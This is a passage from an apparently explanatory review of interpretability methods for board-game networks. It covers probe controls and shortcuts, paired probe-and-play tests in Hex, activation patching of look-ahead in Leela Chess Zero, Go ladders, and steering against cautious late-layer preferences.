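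The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. The prefix method looked like the worst of the three that Li and colleagues compared when judged by selectivity on the trained model, scoring 19.8 against 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But when they used each method to look for real parts of speech in the random model, which had no knowledge of English, the prefix method scored 13.1%, barely more than always guessing the most common label, while the nonlinear probe scored 47.9%. By that standard, the prefix method learned the least on its own. Low selectivity may just mean that a layer makes individual inputs easy to identify, which is no reason to think the layer lacks the concept.

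### Why a selective probe can still read a shortcut

Even a perfect control for memorisation would leave the shortcut problem untouched. Imagine a test on 10,000 groups of stones, where the concept is whether the opponent can capture the group. A shortcut based on size and liberties gives the right answer for 9,990 of them. The other ten are large groups with plenty of liberties that are nevertheless doomed, and the shortcut calls them safe. Suppose also that a probe on an untrained network scores 80% and that a suitable control task gives 55%. (All these figures are invented.)

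| Measure | Probe that reads the shortcut | Probe that reads the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 10,000 groups | 99.9% | 100% |
| Advantage over the untrained network | 19.9 points | 20.0 points |
| Selectivity | 44.9 points | 45.0 points |
| Accuracy on the 9,990 ordinary groups | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 10 rare groups | 0% | 100% |

Only the comparison in the last row distinguishes the probes. The others fail because the network may have learned the shortcut during training. An untrained network lacks the shortcut, so the probe does better on the trained one. The shortcut also applies to groups the probe has never seen, so testing on new groups rules out only memorisation. Restricting the probe to a linear formula doesn't help either, and may make matters worse if the shortcut is stored in a simpler form than the concept. Lovering and colleagues' scrambling corrects for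 a shortcut that only counts pieces, because scrambling doesn't change the count. But a shortcut that counts liberties depends on which stones are adjacent, so scrambling destroys it along with the concept and the probe still looks selective.

Garg's method does better if the researcher already suspects the right shortcut. With size and liberties among the simple inputs, the floor is 99.9%. The first probe then recovers none of the remaining gap and the second recovers all of it. But the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, so both results rest on only ten of the 10,000 groups. The calculation mainly shows that these groups are the wrong ones to test on.

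Fitting a probe raises the same difficulty as training the network. If a layer holds both the shortcut and the concept, fitting on ordinary positions does almost nothing to favour the concept. Experience with image networks suggests that probes often pick up correlates. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) first fitted a normal probe for a concept such as "horse". They then collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe had wrongly accepted, and fitted a second probe to separate these from other pictures without a horse. Over 148 concepts, these second probes, fitted without any examples of the concept, still averaged 74% at detecting it, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also found similar directions in the network's activity, which suggests that the normal probes relied heavily on the same correlates, such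 as a horse's usual surroundings.

Garg re-examined published probes of language models that were meant to detect whether a statement is true. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another could succeed by detecting whether the first number is larger, because those statements are true exactly when it is. That shortcut always gives the wrong answer for statements that one number is *smaller* than another. Probes trained on the first kind of statement and tested on the second scored 7% in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. The 7% score is much worse than guessing, as one would expect if the probe detected which number is larger.

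When the training set contained both kinds of statement, that shortcut no longer worked. Probes trained on the mixture scored 97% in both models on an unrelated test of whether Spanish words had been correctly translated into English, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 49%. So the models did represent something closer to truth, which the first probes had missed because their training examples could be classified without it.

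### Designing a test that separates them

Let ε be the fraction of test positions on which the concept and the shortcut disagree. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − ε) × accuracy where they agree + ε × accuracy where they disagree

If the concept and the shortcut disagree on only 0.1% of test positions (ε = 0.001), raising the probe's accuracy on those positions from 0% to 100% raises its total accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Refitting the probe on a different sample could easily change the total by as much. Researchers therefore have to choose test positions on which the concept and the shortcut disagree, and report the probe's accuracy on them separately.

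Ten such groups are too few to show that a probe is highly accurate, because a probe that is right only 74% of the time gets all ten right about once in twenty attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99%, a probe must get about 300 in a row right. These cases must also be independent, since 300 positions from one game would mostly test the same group repeatedly.

The rare positions should include living groups as well as doomed ones. If every large group with an odd shape is doomed, a probe that detects only "odd shape" will score 100% without detecting whether the group can survive. The living groups should therefore resemble the doomed ones in size, liberties and general shape, but differ in a feature that affects survival, such as a second eye. A probe that relies on the shortcut will then classify both kinds as safe, scoring 100% on the living groups and 0%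 on the doomed ones, which is another reason to report the scores separately. Lovering and colleagues took a similar precaution in Hex, where their boards without a given pattern had the same overall statistics as the boards with it, but with the pattern's pieces moved to random cells. Minimal pairs, two positions that may differ by a single stone, provide the closest match.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a check on this matching. The paper is about detecting whether a language model has trained on its test questions, but the problem is similar because a probe that has to separate two sets will use any difference between them. Braun fits the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences and requires the probe to beat it. For Go, such a classifier could use the move number, the number of stones, and each group's size and liberties. If it can separate the living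 groups from the doomed ones in the test, the matching has failed. Braun also found that the accuracy expected from surface differences alone can vary between layers, in one case by 29.1 percentage points. A score that rises through the network therefore does not by itself show that the layers are computing the concept.

The labels have to come from the rules of the game. If a heuristic engine that relies on the same shortcut labels the 10,000 groups, it will label the ten doomed groups safe. The probe that reads the shortcut will then score 100%, and the probe that reads the concept will score 99.9% overall and zero on the ten rare groups. Even random labeling errors are a problem, because an error rate of 0.1% produces about ten wrong labels, as many as there are rare groups. Stockfish's evaluation scores and the human commentary that Tomlin and colleagues used both have this weakness,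 however useful they are for other purposes.

Finding a true label in Go can require a long search. A researcher can avoid this by building positions where the label has a short proof, for instance by placing uncapturable stones around a group with one single-point eye. The researcher must then build the living groups the same way, or the surrounding stones become a new shortcut.

A test built around one shortcut cannot rule out another that nobody has thought of. When the data change, a probe's score can also fall simply because the new inputs reveal less about the answer. In one of Garg's experiments, which did not involve games, the score (r²) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, although the network recovered about the same share of what the inputs revealed. Board games avoid this problem. A Go position always determines whether a group can be captured, so a fall in accuracy on rare positions must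 come from the network or the probe.

### When a probe fails

A low score may be the fault of the probe rather than the network. Othello-GPT is the clearest example. A linear probe scored 99% when squares were labelled "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Garg's linear probe, which used the labels black, white and empty, scored only 74%, below the 80% achievable without computing any flips. Taken alone, that score would suggest that the network doesn't keep track of the board in any easily readable form. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the "mine" and "theirs" labels suit the network because it has to predict moves for each side in turn. In that paper, a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the network.

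A little algebra shows how the choice of labels can matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

colour = m × s

A linear probe can add m and s in any proportions but cannot multiply them. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear formula gives both a weight of zero and always predicts the average. The probe would then learn nothing about colour from m and s, even if the layer represented both perfectly. It could still recognise empty squares, which would keep its overall score above chance.

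Barez and colleagues caution that low probe accuracy does not justify concluding that a concept is "not encoded". For example, the sparse chess probes of McGrath and colleagues struggled with pawn concepts, but this does not show that the network failed to encode them. A nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails, but it may be computing part of the concept itself, so baselines and controls matter more.

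A probe's failure on rare positions should be interpreted with the same caution. A probe fitted to ordinary Go positions may classify every doomed group as safe because it relies on the shortcut, even though the same layer encodes the concept. The number-comparison probes failed this way. The remedy is to refit the probe with some rare groups included and test it on other rare groups, preferably with different shapes. Success on the new shapes would show that the concept was available in the layer and that the first probe had not detected it.

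The refitted probe needs plenty of examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on 100 pictures per concept, using a layer with far more than 100 numbers, and the probes fitted every training picture correctly for all 148 concepts. A probe on one of AlphaZero's layers, which has 16,384 numbers, could probably fit a few hundred rare positions just as easily, whatever their labels. Its training score would then be uninformative, and a poor score on new shapes might only reflect too few training examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the related point that, for language models, a large representation can be less useful than a simple category when examples are very scarce.

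## Probing and play tested on the same concepts in Hex

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show whether a program acts on a concept the probe detects. Lovering and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted probes to detect each concept in the network's activity and also built positions that the program could win only by acting on that concept.

They chose Hex because its rules are simple but good play is hard. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black needs an unbroken chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White needs one from left to right. Stones never move or leave the board. One side always wins, and Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play. On boards up to 9 by 9, a conventional program called MoHex can play perfectly, so researchers can measure other programs against it.

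### The bridge and the other patterns

Two black stones form a bridge when they do not touch each other but both touch the same two empty cells. If White plays in one of those cells, Black joins the stones by playing in the other, so White cannot separate them even by moving first. Hex players call a guaranteed link of this kind a virtual connection, and *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) describes the bridge as the simplest one.

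Suppose that a solid chain joins one of the black stones to the top edge and another joins the second to the bottom, while White has a chain from the left edge up to A and another from the right edge up to B. If White plays A, Black must reply at B, which completes Black's chain and wins at once. After any other reply, White plays B and wins, because A and B are neighbours. The team tests the bridge with positions of this form.

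The study covers nine patterns from guides for Hex players. The paper gives most of the scores only as charts, so the table describes them in words.

| Pattern | Meaning | Probe result | Play at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Stones inside the board have a guaranteed link | High selectivity, slightly lower when the pattern does not touch the edges | The agent can use them to win |
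| Edge | A single stone has a guaranteed link to an edge | High selectivity | The agent can use it to win |
| Bottleneck, escape | In a forced run along an edge, the defender holds (bottleneck) or the attacker breaks through (escape) | Easy to detect, but low selectivity | The agent can use them to win |
| Dead cell, captured cell | Neither colour gains by filling a dead cell; a player captures a cell by being able to make it dead if the opponent enters | Lower selectivity than most | The agent fills such a cell in about 25% of tests |

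### The agents and the two tests

The agents came from Jones (2021), who trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards of different sizes for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The study's main agent has eight layers of 512 units and examines 64 positions per move. It won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex. Since Black can always win with perfect play, the agent must have made at least one decisive mistake in each game it lost. Lovering and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on three other agents, with two, four and eight layers.

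For each concept, they generated about 2,500 boards, fitted a linear probe to each layer on roughly 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest. They did this with three random seeds. Selectivity here is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe fitted to scrambled boards.

Many of the patterns came in two versions. In the long-term version, the pattern sits somewhere on the board among random enemy stones. In the short-term version, chains connect it to the player's edges, so using the pattern wins the game.

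The tests of play used 100 boards per concept, again with three seeds. The team placed a pattern at random, connected both players' stones to their edges as in the bridge example, and added enough random stones to make the position legal. The agent passed if it found the expected replies and won. The team ran the tests both with search and with the policy head alone.

The team had good reason to use test positions where a wrong move would lose the game, because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed victory, and every possible move had an estimated value above 0.98. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A test that only checked whether the agent completed a bridge would have counted many of these games as failures, although the agent was never in danger of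 losing. Pass rates fell when the team removed the threat of losing from its test positions.

### Where the probes and the play disagreed

Dead and captured cells are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the agent does not reliably act on. In the test for these cells, the agent continued the game against itself and failed if it ever filled the cell in question. However, this test lacks the penalty that makes the others informative, because once one side has a secure win, a wasted move by either side does not change the result. The 25% failure rate therefore includes harmless moves as well as mistakes. A stricter test would count only the moves that turned a won position into a lost one, which MoHex could have checked on a board of this size.

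The two ladder patterns, bottleneck and escape, show the opposite mismatch. The agent learned to use them, but their selectivity was low because probes could detect them easily even on scrambled boards. This may be because ladders run along the edges and so can appear in relatively few places. A researcher who relied on selectivity alone might have concluded that the network had barely learned these patterns.

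The third mismatch was that the agent's play began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes did. The team counted a score as improving once it was 5% above its starting value. This makes the comparison somewhat rough, because the two scores have different starting values. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no labels right but is much less likely to find the correct cell.

The "halfway" point may have come early in terms of computation. Jones saved copies of each agent at intervals that grew exponentially with the computation spent, and the study's charts suggest that it measures progress by counting these copies.

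### Did the search discover the concepts?

The agent began passing the tests earlier in training with search than with the policy head alone. The first measure to rise was the share of tests in which the correct move scored at least one standard deviation above the average move. For the bridge, this early preference for the correct move became a usable skill about 60% of the way through training.

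Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later, as training adjusts the policy head to match the search. Jones's measurements of playing strength fit this account. For each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent needed about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to remain equally strong, until it was examining only one position per move.

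But an agent can find the right move without having the concept. In the bridge test, Black's correct reply ends the game immediately. The search applies the rules of Hex exactly, so when it tries that reply it gets a certain win rather than an estimate. With 64 positions to examine and fewer than 81 empty cells, it could find the reply largely by trying moves, even if the network had no representation of a bridge. The results show that search made the agent's play correct before the policy head could manage alone, but not that the search contained anything that would count as a bridge in a different position.

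A further experiment supports this reading. Jones's networks receive the board as a plain list of cells, with no information about which cells touch. The team took the first-layer weights for each cell and compared them by dot product, a measure of how similar two lists of numbers are. By the 15th of 20 saved copies, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This structure first appeared around the middle of training, but after the first improvements in play. So the agent had started to pass tests about connections before its first layer showed clear signs of encoding which cells connect. The search did not need that information from the network, because the rules supply it. (The network could also have stored the layout in a form that this comparison misses.)

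### Which layers held the concepts

By the end of training, probes for the long-term versions usually did best in the middle layers, and probes for the short-term versions did best in the final ones. The shallower networks showed the same tendency. The team also saw it in the chess results of McGrath and colleagues, where probes for whether a king is in check did best in later layers than probes for material imbalance, though the team only read the published charts informally.

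They offer two possible explanations. A pattern that wins immediately depends on chains across the whole board, which may take more layers to compute. It also directly affects the choice of move, so it may be most visible near the output.

A probe could also separate many of the short-term boards by detecting whether the player is winning. On a board with a bridge, the player's chain is one reply from completion. On the matching board without one, the bridge's stones are elsewhere, which usually breaks the chain. The final layers should contain information about who is winning because the value head depends on it. Scrambling the boards would not reveal this problem, since it destroys the winning chain as well as the bridge. The two groups of probes also covered different patterns, with ladders and edge links only in the short-term group and dead and captured cells only in the long-term group.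 The difference between layers may be real, but it is weak evidence that the network moves a single concept from one place to another.

### What the paired tests add

Pairing a probe with a test of play makes the errors of each easier to catch. The Hex study also used boards from a generator rather than from the agent's own games, so when the agent passes the test, its skill must extend at least somewhat beyond familiar positions. Passing is better evidence of generality than a probe's success on more games of the kind it was fitted to.

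The evidence that the network *uses* what the probe detects is much weaker. Two scores can rise together during training without either depending on the other. The team acknowledges not having shown that errors in recognising a concept on a particular board lead to errors in play on that board. Even if the two kinds of error occurred on the same boards, they could have a common cause, such as a crowded position that makes both tasks harder. Because the tests measure moves, they also do not show how the value head responds to a bridge.

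A more serious problem is that one shortcut could pass all the forced tests. In each test the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could pass by following the rule "block the opponent's chain", as the team itself points out. In the bridge example, an agent following this rule would choose B without considering Black's two stones. The team replies that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts and that the agent would still have to use each pattern to block. The first point is weak, because some chains may be harder to block than others. The second is stronger for the larger patterns, where a player may have to choose among several replies, than for the bridge, where only one cell stops the chain.

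A different position would separate recognising the bridge from blocking threats. Black would have an intact bridge and another link that still needs one move to become safe, with White several moves from winning. An agent that treats the bridge as connected can leave it alone and secure the other link. An agent that only blocks immediate threats has no reason to secure that link and may waste its move filling in the bridge. For the probe, a useful minimal pair would differ only in one white stone, which moves from a distant cell to A. Black's two stones would be the same distance apart in both positions but safely linked only in the first. The team's boards without a bridge would rarely include such a near miss, because their black stones were scattered at random.

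### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the paired tests in Hex, even though the original experiments took only about 24 hours on a single graphics card and the team published its code. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found signs of the same concepts in a different kind of network on a 19-by-19 board. This network assigns weights, called attention, to the parts of the board it draws on. In one example the attention highlighted only the black stones needed for a win, and in another it highlighted virtual connections. The paper offers these examples as illustrations and does not pair them with tests of the network's play.

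Search does not always seem to have to come first. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted new probes to successive copies of an agent trained without a built-in search, and found that its representations of two concepts relevant to planning largely emerged early in training. A network can therefore learn such concepts without a search to copy them from, but the agent was trained on a different task, so this result does not settle what happened in Hex.

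Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, see a similarity between the Hex results and their own work on Oware and checkers, where the largest agents became better at judging late positions and worse at judging early ones. However, that is a difference between stages of the game and is not evidence about the network's layers.

In the closest follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson also compared probes with play, this time in chess. Instead of building test positions, they changed the training. They trained Stockfish's neural network repeatedly, each time leaving out every position that contained a chosen feature. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and they used the loss in strength to measure the feature's importance.

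| Feature missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are between three and four points. Probes on the normal network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, yet leaving out the bishop pair reduced playing strength about twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Across the six features, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in strength was 0.69. When Pálsson and Björnsson instead used the *drop* in probe accuracy caused by the restricted training, the correlation was 0.83 with a linear probe and 0.92 with a small neural network as the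 probe. Six features are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the bishop and knight pairs show that features with similar probe scores can differ in how much they affect play.

This intervention shows that training on certain positions matters, but not which activity inside the finished network produces the benefit. Leaving out positions may also remove other useful knowledge they teach.

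## Changing a network's internal activity to see what it uses

Pálsson and Björnsson left positions out of training, which changes the whole network at once. To find out which internal activity a trained network depends on, researchers alter that activity while the network evaluates a position and measure how the output changes. Most of this work in board games uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and measures the output of the policy head with search switched off.

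### Activation patching on one chess puzzle

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a puzzle that White wins by moving a knight to g6, giving check. Black has to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the file in front of Black's king, and White's rook checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. The paper counts a move by either side as one move, so the knight makes the first move, the pawn the second and the rook the third.

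Leela's network is well suited to such experiments because it keeps separate activity for each square. Each of its 15 layers has 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer also has 24 components called attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The policy head's score for an ordinary move depends on the final activity on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

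Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.
2. Run it on an altered copy of the position in which the move no longer works, and save the activity. In this example the copy differs only on h6, a square that the rook's check has to cross.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activity on one square with the saved activity for that square. The later layers then compute as usual.
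4. Record how far the log odds fall, and repeat for other squares and layers.

In the early layers, the log odds fall most after a patch on h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, patching h4 has a large effect, and in the late layers, patching g6 has the largest. The contents of h4 are the same on both boards, so its activity can differ only because earlier layers have brought in information from other squares. Replacing that activity makes the network less likely to sacrifice the knight, so the choice of the first move depends on activity at the square where the rook will land on the third move.

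Ablation removes activity instead of replacing it, usually by setting it to zero. It doesn't need an altered position, but it can put the later layers in a state that no real position would produce. Patching reduces this risk because each replacement comes from a real run of the network, although the mix of original and replaced activity may still be unnatural. But patching can only detect information that differs between the two positions. If both have eight pawns, patching can't show whether the network uses the number of pawns.

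### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that Leela was unlikely to solve by recognising a simple pattern. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

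They chose the altered positions in a similar way. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred copies by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. A usable copy had to cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% while barely changing the probability from the smaller, weaker network. This focuses the test on what Leela computes and the smaller network does not.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect from patching any of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55 across puzzles.

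The team then looked for how this information reaches the first move's square. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, stood out. A head assigns each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that controls how much information passes from one square to the other. Setting only the weight from the third move's square to the first move's to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

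Other heads match the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, and similar groups for bishops and rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from its destination square to any square except the one the rook had come from. The network could still represent the move but had less access to its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the matching piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

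Finally, a probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Together, the probe and the interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because they connect the information a probe can read to the network's choice of move.

The effects vary more between puzzles than these averages suggest. In 83% of the selected puzzles the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% in the original collection. In the remaining puzzles the effects were weaker, and the result for L12H12 reversed, with more damage from zeroing the other 4,095 weights than from zeroing the one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences between the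 groups. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

Cruz also extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the squares of these moves affects the first move in many groups of puzzles. Probes predict the seventh move's square with low accuracy, but still better than probes on an untrained network. The same capture patterns predict which squares matter whether the captures occur at moves one to three or three to five. In another 609 puzzles, Leela split its probability about equally between two promising first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network were comparing the two lines.

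The opponent's moves are an exception. Probes can read them, but patching their squares has little direct effect when those squares differ from the ones in the player's own moves. The measurement may explain this. Jenner and colleagues note that suppressing the opponent's best reply should, if anything, make the player's first move look better. A test that records only falls in the correct move's log odds could therefore miss the network's use of this information.

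These studies show that the policy uses activity associated with future moves, but not that this activity represents the consequences of those moves correctly in general. Activity on h4 might reflect a calculation that the rook will give checkmate after the pawn captures, or a learned pattern such as "a rook can reach a file that a sacrifice opens". Either would make the patch effective. Cruz acknowledges being unable to distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network reuses the same mechanism later in a line, which suggests something general, but the mechanism also depends on the type of capture, which suggests a set of specialised rules.

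### Ladders in Go

A ladder tests the same ability over a longer distance. It is a forced chase in which the fleeing group escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker. The breaker may be far away when the chase begins, so two boards that differ only in whether it is present make a natural pair for patching. Comparing them also tests the ladder's outcome, which is the hard part and which Tomlin and colleagues did not label.

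Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, learned to recognise ladder breakers from only the positions of the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it is. Its largest network has 40 blocks of layers and keeps 256 values, called channels, for each point on the board. Patching shows that its response to ladder breakers depends on a very small part of this network, with one channel far more important than the rest. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, and this channel becomes informative almost as early as that limit allows.

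This is good evidence that Leela Zero uses a signal about ladder breakers, but it doesn't show whether that signal remains correct in unusual ladders. The experiment would be less informative in KataGo, which receives ladder information in its input.

### Features smaller than a square or a head

Patching a whole square replaces everything the network stores there, which may include the position of a pawn, the reach of a bishop and the prospects of several moves. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the activity of a newer Leela network into smaller parts. They trained substitutes for its attention and its other processing steps. Each substitute has 16,384 possible features per layer, of which only 30 are active on any square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight is here" or "an enemy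 rook covers this square along its row". The team could then remove a feature, or copy it to another square, and follow the effects through later layers.

For the knight sacrifice on g6, this method found much the same mechanism as patching did. Features on g6 represent that Black's pawn can capture there, features on h4 represent the rook's attack, and later features carry information from h4 back to g6. Because the mechanism also appears in a second network, it is less likely to be a peculiarity of the first.

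In another of their examples, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen and Black's own knight on g7 stops a rook on f7 from defending h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7, falsely signalling that the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network's choice evidently depends on whether the rook defends h7, and the queen capture correctly becomes less likely when it does.

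The network's choice also depended on a white pawn on g2 that played no part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The queen's capture is checkmate with or without the pawn, so a network that based its choice on whether the move is checkmate would have chosen it in both positions.

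Lin and colleagues call this error "defensive fixation". They propose that the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, which leads the network to prefer cautious moves. Removing the pawn feature raised the mating move's probability by about 62 percentage points, so the feature clearly matters in this position, but their tests of the intermediate steps support only a small part of the proposed explanation. Suppressing a feature related to queen exchanges, with twice the strength of a simple removal, raised the probability by only 3.6 points. The substitutes are also imperfect, and at some layers account for as little as about 60% of the variation in the original activity. Such errors are rare, since the network solved 99.6% of a sample of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

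### Solutions that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined thousands of errors made by the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To see which move each layer favours, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy head. Using similar difficulty filters on the Lichess puzzles, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, in which the correct first move leads at some layer but not in the final output. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if Leela also gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played.

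| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for the third move, at best | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of the correct move at the layer before last | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of the correct move in the final output | 16% | 80% |
| Value head's average win probability before the correct move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head's average win probability after it | 75.6% | 88.6% |

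An early layer could rank the right move first by luck, because early layers favour crude captures and 77.9% of the solutions in the forgotten set are captures. The team therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead. They could apply patching to 5,597 of the forgotten puzzles, and in 85.9% of these, a patch on the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. The single weight in L12H12 also mattered, much as it did in solved puzzles.

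To show that look-ahead contributed to the discarded solution, the team used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the team cut all the head's other weights. Also cutting a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. About 900 puzzles therefore directly support the complete account, in which the network represents a future move, depends on it to reach the intermediate solution and then discards that solution. The true number may be higher because the information can travel by other routes. In many of the remaining puzzles, the network may have found the correct move by simpler means.

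When Leela discards a correct solution found in an earlier layer, it usually does so in the last layer. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Yet the last layer greatly improves play overall. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the final output was rated 2,268, almost 600 points above the layer before it.

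Results on the puzzles show how training could favour this trade. The team ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each puzzle and compared its visit counts, which are the policy head's training target, with the network's predictions. On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so the target was right. The last layer increased the policy's training loss by an average of 0.51 nats on forgotten puzzles and reduced it by an average of 0.50 on solved ones. There were 2.7 solved puzzles for every forgotten one, so the layer lowered the total loss even on these puzzles. Ordinary games contain fewer winning sacrifices than puzzle collections do, so training would gain little from correcting this failure, as with other rare failures.

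### Steering against safe play

The team's explanation is that late layers apply "safety priors", learned preferences for cautious moves that are sensible in most positions. They tested it by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's activity. For a score c such as the opponent's threats, taken from Stockfish 8's evaluation, they first defined the policy's preference as the average change in the score over all legal moves m:

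preference = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Here π(m) is the probability of the move, and a higher c is better for the player. They then calculated the direction v in a layer's activity that would increase this preference most, averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games, and changed the activity h on every square to

h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × v

A negative α pushes the policy away from the preference. The most effective setting used α = −0.5 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, with the score for the opponent's threats. This made the policy give less weight to reducing those threats, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting.

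That figure cannot show how often steering makes the network fail puzzles it would otherwise solve, because the unsteered network fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. A separate set of 10,000 puzzles includes ones the network already solved. On that set, steering fixed 519 failures but made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved (about 1.5% of them). Overall, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%.

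Puzzles may make this result look better than it is, because they favour aggression. Their answers are usually forcing moves, and hardly any require the player to see that a sacrifice fails and defend instead. A better test would pair each winning sacrifice with a similar position in which a small change makes it lose. If steering merely made the policy bolder, the policy would choose the sacrifice in both positions. It would choose only the winning sacrifice if steering instead removed excess caution that had been overriding a correct calculation. Measuring how steering affects playing strength in ordinary games would also help to distinguish these explanations.

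The gains suggest that some of the effect comes from bolder play. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the set of 10,000 and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. That means about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles with no earlier solution to restore. In those 240, steering may have strengthened a calculation that was too weak to determine the preferred move at any layer, or it may have favoured checks and captures, one of which happened to be right.

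### Whether "safety prior" names a cause

Several controls suggest that the benefit didn't come from disturbance alone. Random directions helped much less. The team also chose the score, layer and strength on half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half. In all 200 random splits, the chosen score was related to safety, and in 180 it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. Steering at layer 2 was almost as effective, but about three quarters of its benefit for forgotten puzzles appeared only in the last layer. This early intervention seems to have weakened the final reversal more than it improved the intermediate solution.

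The team also considered whether the scores simply mark certain kinds of move. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Scores that distinguish such moves from others tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.37 on two measures of success. Three of the four safety scores still worked better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers. This counts against the explanation, because that score describes safety most directly.

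The method is also partly circular. The direction v is defined by its effect on the policy's choice of moves, so pushing against v should produce riskier moves whatever normally causes the cautious ones. If the last layer penalised any move that temporarily loses material, the network would make the same errors, and steering towards riskier moves would correct many of them, even if nothing in the network represented safety.

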